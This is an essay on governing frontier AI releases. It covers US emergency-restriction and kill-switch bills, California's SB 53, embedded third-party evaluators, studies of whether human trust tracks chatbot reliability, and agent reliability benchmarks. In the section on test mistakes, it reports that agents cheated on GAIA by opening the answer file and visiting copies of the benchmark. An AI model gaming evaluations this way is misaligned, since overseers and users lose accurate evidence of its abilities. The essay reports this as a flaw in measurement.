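1. The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explains in writing why there is no time. The secretary can then issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must share all the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and rule within 30 days of the request.
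3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written facts and reasons. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

This is far more than Anthropic got in June, but until a final order replaced a provisional one, a developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The June suspension lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a secretary could impose and lift another suspension of that length before any judge examined the evidence. The only review in that time would be a hearing run by the secretary or an officer the secretary chose.

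Officials might also avoid the bill's safeguards. The bill would make its procedure the only lawful way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter reportedly concerned use by foreign military intelligence, which does not clearly qualify as such a risk. A future secretary could cite a lesser danger and rely on export law again. Conner demands that the safeguards apply whatever authority officials use, which would prevent this.

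The second bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

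Accounts differ on when the secretary could act. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Tom's Hardware describes orders issued when a deployed model causes such harm, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes orders issued after catastrophic incidents. If the secretary could act only after a catastrophe, the bill would not have covered Fable 5, since nobody had reported one. Under either version, an order could not shut down downloaded copies of an open model.

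The table compares the FRONTIER Act with what Conner and Rasser ask for.

| Safeguard | Conner | Rasser | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Clear requirements for models and mandatory disclosure of restrictions | Unclassified findings | Publication of final orders, with redactions |
| Time limit | Temporary, with no length given | Lapses without a written determination in 30 days | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
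| Courts | Judicial review | Judicial review | Review of final orders |
| Congress | Possibly a power to override | The agency expires unless Congress renews it | Notice within three days, no override |
| Partial measures | Not specified | Four levels of response | Orders can cover particular users or uses |

A congressional override would probably be weaker than it sounds. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has had to pass a law to cancel an executive action, and the president can veto that law. A president who supported a restriction could therefore keep it unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto. Congress would have more control if restrictions expired after, say, 60 days unless it voted to extend them.

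Neither bill has become law. If they have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### SB 53 and the embedded evaluators

A judge can decide whether officials followed the rules but cannot test a model, so supporters of a lawful gate want outside verifiers to do that. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to set limits on frontier development that outsiders can verify and audit.

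In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required third-party audits and a shutdown mechanism and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, as Lawfare recounts. A year later, the state started instead with disclosure, passing a milder law called Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

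Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that every frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a model and must report safety incidents. Companies may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

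SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but critics say it does too little to make them use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to putting the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which California trusts the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

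Singer and colleagues think this helps with what they call an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 requires companies to produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. Much depends on details California has not settled, such as how much a framework must contain and which incident reports officials should look at first. Singer and colleagues also say the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

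The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

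The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas, which would probably stop California from enforcing much of SB 53. Large developers would have up to a year to publish the frameworks that federal law would require. Congress could avoid a gap by leaving state laws in force until then.

For now, the closest outside access depends on agreements with the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

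OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a lot if a report is due just before a release.

Even narrow redactions can remove much of the important evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found especially informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may well be right, but although readers can still learn what METR concluded, they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

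Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could also redact the public version of a verifier's report, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials could read the full text, and if one challenged a redaction as too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. That seems clearly better than letting the company alone decide what to redact.

### Old thresholds, paid verifiers and secret evidence

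Critics of AI legislation often say that it will soon be out of date. This is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model, which uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that figure every year. After a year, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁶ operations. That would not exceed the threshold, so the emergency power would not apply to the model. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

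Congress could fix this by letting officials raise or lower the threshold, or by defining frontier models by what they can do. But delegating definitions can leave them unsettled for years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term and building up the government's capacity first. But this objection has little force against the procedural safeguards, because a right to hear the reasons for a restriction and challenge them will be as useful in ten years as it is now.

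A harder problem is that verifiers depend on the companies they check. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to show they are independent of the industry, and the department could revoke a licence if models the verifier passed proved unsafe. But the developer would still hire the verifier. If a contract is worth $5 million a year, a verifier that expects to lose the next five years' work after a harsh report has $25 million at stake, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

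Rasser wants several competing evaluators, paid for with public funding instead of industry fees. Competition could make matters worse if developers choose their own verifier, because they could choose the most lenient one. Competition would work better if the department assigned verifiers.

Public money would not remove every tie, because the experts move between the same few employers. After working on the Carnegie guide, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined a California state agency, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the guide. Rasser's proposed cooling-off rules would discourage such moves but could also make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

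The industry worries instead that verifiers will see too much. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act would let companies impose confidentiality rules, which can reduce that risk. But verifiers would add little if they saw only what companies were willing to publish.

Government secrets are harder to handle. Suppose the commerce secretary suspends a model because a spy has reported that a foreign agency is using it to plan an attack. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to share with the developer all the information behind the order. The secretary could either expose the spy or leave out the report and defend the order with weaker evidence. The bill allows classified annexes for Congress but not for the hearing. Congress could let a judge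 and security-cleared lawyers for the developer examine such evidence in private. The public would still have to rely on the judge, but someone outside the administration would have seen the evidence and heard the developer's reply.

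## Whether people's trust follows a model's reliability

Polling the public is cheaper and faster than using outside verifiers, hearings or judges. If people trusted reliable models and distrusted unreliable ones, officials could use polls as a rough test of which models to restrict. But trust might depend on something else, such as a chatbot's friendly tone or people's fear of losing their jobs. A poll would then measure how people feel without helping officials decide which models to restrict.

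Psychologists have studied trust in machines for decades, starting with autopilots, alarms and forecasting software. With chatbots, researchers can set the error rate in advance and see whether people notice.

### What well-placed trust requires

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, examines how people come to rely on machines too much or too little. A pilot who trusts an autopilot too much may leave it on in weather it cannot handle, which Lee and See call misuse, while one who trusts it too little may switch it off and fly worse by hand, which they call disuse. They want designers to aim for appropriate reliance instead of as much trust as possible. O'Neill takes a similar view of trust in people.

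Trust can match reliability on average and still be misplaced. Someone who gives every system 70% trust will be right on average if systems succeed 70% of the time, even though she cannot tell a good system from a bad one. Lee and See therefore also considered resolution, which is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes, and specificity, which is whether people trust the particular function that works well or just the machine as a whole. A gatekeeper who wanted to use public trust would need resolution most, because he has to choose between models.

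Reliance also depends on how people rate their own ability. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a classic view that people hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than themselves. Someone who thinks she spells badly may therefore accept every correction from a spellchecker she considers mediocre.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, is the best-known evidence that people's trust can fail to match a model's reliability. In its experiments, people could bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. If people reacted to chatbots the same way, a reliable, widely used model could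 end up with a worse reputation than an unreliable one that few people had tried.

More recent evidence on chatbots points the other way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with either a language model or another person. Participants followed the model's advice 83% of the time and the person's 65%, although they learned the correct answer after each conversation. One likely reason this result differs from earlier findings on statistical forecasts is that a chatbot can argue for its answer. In another experiment, talking with the model persuaded people much more often than being given only its answer.

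### Right and wrong answers look alike

People can judge a model by the answer in front of them or by its record. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the first kind of judgment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right. Most participants knew too little to answer the questions themselves, so they had to rely on the model's explanation.

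A participant who cannot tell a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one will give the right one the higher estimate half the time. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants did so about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities were therefore a fairly good signal of when a model was likely to be wrong, but most of that information did not reach participants.

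Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations of different lengths for the same answers. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence.

People trusted the model's answers less when they came with phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. Their own answers did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give people a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of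 the time.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with an answer attributed to a fictional model called Theta, though the text came from ChatGPT and Perplexity. They preregistered the experiment, committing to their analysis before collecting the data. The table gives the share of participants who submitted the same answer as Theta.

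| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is mostly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people get right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

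Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open a source.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. Agreement with wrong answers was 83% when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it was not. People do notice signs of unreliability in the text, but most still agreed with the contradictory answers.

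### What people learn from a model's mistakes

A model's record should be a better guide than its prose, if people know it. Jones and colleagues tested whether people use that record. Each participant discussed five two-option questions with a real model, which the researchers told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far participants still followed the model.

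When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the previously accurate model 67% of the time and the previously inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. This small difference is probably due to chance, since Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. Even four false answers in a row did not reduce people's trust when nobody told them the answers were false.

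Jones and colleagues also found that people's trust tended to start high and fall when they saw errors, rather than build as the model performed well. People may therefore trust a new model before they have evidence that it is reliable. How soon they lose that trust depends on the task. A programmer finds out within seconds if a chatbot's code does not run, but a tenant who asks about a legal deadline may not learn for months, if ever, that the answer was wrong.

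The experiment also made learning unusually easy by using a chatbot that was always wrong, which no company sells. Suppose one model gets 1% of its answers wrong and another gets 3% wrong, and a user checks 50 answers from each. There is a 39% chance that she finds at least one error from the better model, and a 22% chance that she finds none from the worse one. Even a user who checked every answer and remembered the results perfectly would often rank the two models wrongly or be unable to rank them.

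Real users do not learn perfectly either. Biswas and colleagues had 240 Americans make 30 decisions each with a simulated assistant that gave scripted answers. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

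The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how far evidence should change a belief. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Suppose a woman expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven answers right and three wrong. It then gets three of the next ten right. She should now count ten right out of 20 and lower her estimate to 50%. If she moved only half as far, her estimate would still be 60%, twice the assistant's true rate on the grammar task.

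Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, even though the tasks were unrelated. Biswas and colleagues think a rational person would have started afresh. That seems too strict, because an assistant that is good at one task may well be good at others. But the habit is dangerous when an assistant's abilities are uneven, because someone whose chatbot writes excellent emails may trust it too readily with a tax return.

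Distrust can spread in the same way. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. An embarrassing failure by one company's model could therefore reduce people's trust in a competitor's model, even though that model had not changed.

Some of the differences in trust existed before people saw the assistant answer any questions. For each extra point people scored on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation, their initial estimates were about eight points higher on average. In a poll, these differences would look the same as differences in people's experience of AI.

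People also react to which mistakes a system makes and when. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators. A simulated classifier then labelled 14 images for them. Some participants saw no mistakes. The rest each saw one, always something harmless flagged as dangerous, so the error rate was the same for everyone who saw a mistake.

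Trust nevertheless varied, averaging 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5 when a severe mistake came on the last image and 3.35 when a minor one did. Severity is a good reason to trust a system less, since a false alarm in a war zone can get someone killed. The timing of a mistake matters much less to how good the classifier is, but average trust was still lower after a late mistake (3.01) than after an early one (3.11).

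These effects are fairly weak. The paper reports that severity alone accounts for 4% of the variation in trust, but its test statistic implies about 1%. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who saw no mistakes, the evidence that late, severe mistakes are especially damaging to trust did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The individual comparisons that met that standard all came from the military version.

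### Confidence scores and fact-checking

If people cannot judge reliability for themselves, a developer could tell them how sure the system is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people who solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system. Accuracy improved by 20% when the system's confidence scores were well calibrated, but by only 2% when they were badly calibrated. People's trust followed the reliability that the system reported, even when the report was inaccurate. They tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong, and badly calibrated scores also led them to reject correct advice that came with low confidence.

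A confidence label also has to mean the same thing to everyone who reads it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) interviewed eight AI users about these labels. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, and one assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, deciding in advance which chatbot answers would be correct. Labels and sources slightly changed how much people trusted the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues had also found that results mattered more than presentation when people could see the results. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label.

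People can also look up the answers themselves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with answers from GPT-4.1, chosen so that each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two participants consulted a website that was not an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

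The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers, but people who trusted chatbots were less likely to check. They also did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so it may partly reflect how the task went.

Participants could partly tell good answers from bad. The odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right. But half of them used a chatbot with a warm style, full of emojis and enthusiasm, and that style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. This would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it.

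Using a model's answer without checking it is sometimes reasonable. Current models could answer most of the questions that earlier models had failed, so Yazan and colleagues wrote most of their questions themselves. When a model is usually right, checking every answer makes sense for drug doses but not for a pub quiz. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That figure could include a lot of low-stakes work where checking would waste time.

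### What Americans do and what they tell pollsters

National surveys show Americans using AI more without trusting it much. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. In November, NORC also asked 1,090 adults how much they trusted information from AI. Only 5% trusted it a lot, 45% trusted it somewhat, and half trusted it little or not at all. NORC did not ask about trust in the earlier surveys, so the data cannot show whether trust rose along with use.

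People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. About 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, which may be right, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two effects. Trust was also higher among people with more education and higher incomes, who may use AI differently and for different purposes.

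Whether people use AI is an imperfect guide to whether they trust it. NORC's figures imply that about one in five American adults use AI in their personal lives but have little or no trust in what it tells them. That is nearly a third of those who use it personally. Another 8% or so of adults trust AI's information but never use it. Officials who judged trust by counting users would wrongly count the first group as trusting AI and leave out the second.

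Americans' attitudes to AI in general have become more negative. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. But people's opinion of AI's performance improved between 2023 and 2026. The share who think AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice.

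Americans had a somewhat better opinion of AI's abilities in 2026 than in 2023, according to Gallup, but their view of its harm barely changed. In 2023, 40% thought AI did more harm than good, almost the same as in 2026, and trust in businesses was slightly lower than it is now. These figures don't show that Americans trust AI less as they find it more capable, but the lack of change in perceived harm is still a problem for anyone who wants to infer reliability from polls.

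The decline since 2025 was sharpest among people aged 18 to 29. Their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share who see more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Yet in NORC's November survey, this age group was the most likely to use AI in their personal lives, with 73% doing so at least occasionally.

Worry about jobs may be part of the explanation. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, and among young adults the share rose by 13 points. Gallup does not show that this fear caused the other changes. If it did cause them, better models could make attitudes worse. An accountant, for example, may well dislike AI more once it is reliable enough to do her work.

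### From one answer to national opinion

The experiments cannot explain these national trends because they measure something much narrower. Participants decide within minutes whether to accept one answer, for a few cents or course credit, whereas Gallup asks about harm to society and the conduct of businesses. Someone could accept a chatbot's answer about dolphins and still believe that AI will ruin her profession.

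Most participants were students or people who take online studies for money, and they are probably more comfortable with computers than the average voter. Many people dropped out of the study by Yazan and colleagues when they learned they had to install a browser extension. Outside the laboratory, people learn about AI from friends, employers and the news as well as from their own use, and none of these experiments tested how those other sources affect their trust.

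Someone who defends using public trust as a guide could reply that individual errors cancel out in a large poll. If 1,000 people each have a 60% chance of picking the more reliable of two models, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will almost always pick the more reliable one.

But the experiments suggest that many of the mistakes are related. Long explanations and a warm tone push people's judgments in the same direction, so asking more people would not remove the error. If the less reliable of two models is also the friendlier one, a poll of a million users could show as clear a preference for it as a poll of 1,000. Gallup and NORC also ask about AI in general, so officials could not have used their results to decide whether to worry more about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

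All these experiments concern task reliability, which users can sometimes observe. Decisions about release also involve the reliability of safeguards, which is much harder for users to see. Amazon's researchers found the gap in Fable 5's protections because they were looking for it, and an ordinary customer who used the model for recipes or spreadsheets would have had no reason to notice. If people cannot learn from four wrong answers in a row without feedback, they are unlikely to learn from safeguard failures in other people's conversations.

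Users notice the drawbacks of safeguards. When Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, programmers had reason to think the model had become worse. Customers might trust a model more if its developer removed the safeguards.

Trust responds to reliability when people soon find out whether an answer was right and errors are common enough to notice. Spellcheckers and coding assistants often meet those conditions, but a model that might help a criminal attack a hospital does not, because almost none of its users would see the failure before the attack. If officials restricted the models people trusted least, they would be choosing partly by tone, length of answer and the user's temperament, and hardly at all by the danger the restriction is meant to prevent.

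## Whether reliability can be measured well enough to decide a release

Since most users cannot tell how reliable a model is, officials who want to base a release decision on reliability have to test for it. Current tests are fairly good at comparing models and finding common faults. They are much worse at showing that a rare disaster will not happen, which is what officials most want to know beforehand.

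### Four parts of reliability

Most published tests report accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. Researchers at Princeton University, including Kapoor and Narayanan, complained in a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology that benchmark tests measure almost nothing else.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a fuller set of measures for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a database to carry out a task in several steps. They looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four recurring concerns:

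- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or a date arrives in a different format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule while doing legitimate work, and how much harm that could do.

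All four concern task reliability. Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, so their scores do not cover safeguard reliability.

Their main measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task it always solves (p = 1) and also on a task it never solves (p = 0), because in both cases the result never varies. It scores 0 on a task it solves half the time.

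Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate on a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight and always fails the other two, so each task and the agent overall score 1. The second solves each task 80% of the time, so each task and the agent overall score (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A company could assign a person the two tasks the first agent fails and let the agent do the rest, but someone would have to check everything the second agent did.

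Robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under disturbance to its ordinary accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when people reword their requests scores 0.9.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

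The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 2%. A shop might tolerate the minor violations, but a bank could hardly accept serious ones at that rate. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety score is also an average, so whoever decides on a release would need to count serious violations separately.

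### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. They ran each model on every task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

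Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its results vary more between attempts.

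Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules than earlier ones, and the most capable model from each company complied best. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models also handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

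Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, still had no model newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in late November 2026. It did not include Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, the models that officials held back in June. Nobody has shown whether the slow progress continued in the models that a gate would cover.

The highest outcome consistency score on the tracker is 0.87. An agent would score about that if, on one task in five, one of its five attempts gave a different result from the other four, and its results never varied on the remaining tasks. That may be good enough for planning a holiday, but an insurer could not let such an agent settle claims without review.

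One objection is that reliability will come with capability, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but answer that current models are far from perfect and that models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The tracker's results give this some support, since two agents that each solved about half their tasks scored 0.55 and 0.67 for outcome consistency.

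But the tracker also gives the objection some support, because the six most accurate agents have the six highest overall reliability scores. Part of the reason is that Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so a rise in accuracy from 30% to 80% would lift its score from 0.3 to 0.8 even though its confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures. Predictability also varies far more between agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, than consistency or robustness does. The gains in reliability that are independent of accuracy may therefore be even smaller than the headline result suggests.

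Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they ran each with only one set of supporting software. They used a language model to judge rule violations, and that model makes mistakes. Where they could, they also chose settings that minimized variation in the models' answers, so the same agents may be less consistent in practice.

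### Mistakes in the tests

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and most agents' predictability scores improved without the faulty tasks.

A different problem with GAIA was that agents could cheat. The correct answers were in a file that an agent could open, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The Princeton team blocked both methods before publishing its final results. An agent that looks up the answers would seem accurate and consistent without showing whether it can do the work.

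The team's first formula for outcome consistency was also wrong, because it scored any task with even one odd result as zero. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the formula above corrects it.

That version still scores an agent slightly too high if the aim is to predict future behaviour. The agent that solves every task 80% of the time should score 0.36, but by luck it will succeed in all five attempts on about a third of its tasks. Its score would average about 0.49 over many tasks. The Princeton team chose the formula to describe the runs it observed, which is reasonable for research. Someone deciding on a release needs to predict future runs, and would need either more attempts per task or a correction for luck.

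The readers could find the mistake because the formula was public. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so outsiders could not find a wrong answer key or a bad formula in it. This strengthens Liu's case for having an outside research centre check the benchmark.

Developers also revise their own results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported in September that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's figures and was still changing others after launch. An official who had relied on the launch figures would have needed to check them again.

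### Guessing in the newest models

More recent results cover one kind of task reliability, whether a model declines to answer a question it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

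The differences between companies are large. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The newer model does better on general intelligence but guesses more often when it lacks the answer.

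A low hallucination rate does not make a model the best choice for everyone, because a model can achieve it by declining many questions it could have answered. The table shows results across all the questions. The "wrong" and "no full answer" columns are estimates derived from the accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis publishes.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
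|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Carbon. Out of 100 questions, switching from Carbon to Fable adds 21 right answers and about seven wrong ones. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A journalist who checks every fact would probably choose Fable, while a pharmacist with no time to check might choose Carbon or Argon, so no single pass mark would suit both.

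A model's rate can also depend on its settings. Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so it could fail or pass a 10% limit depending on which setting a customer uses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the test has 3,000 questions and that each model answers them once. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would give the same answer if asked again.

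### Longer tasks

METR developed the time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the time people need for the software tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours.

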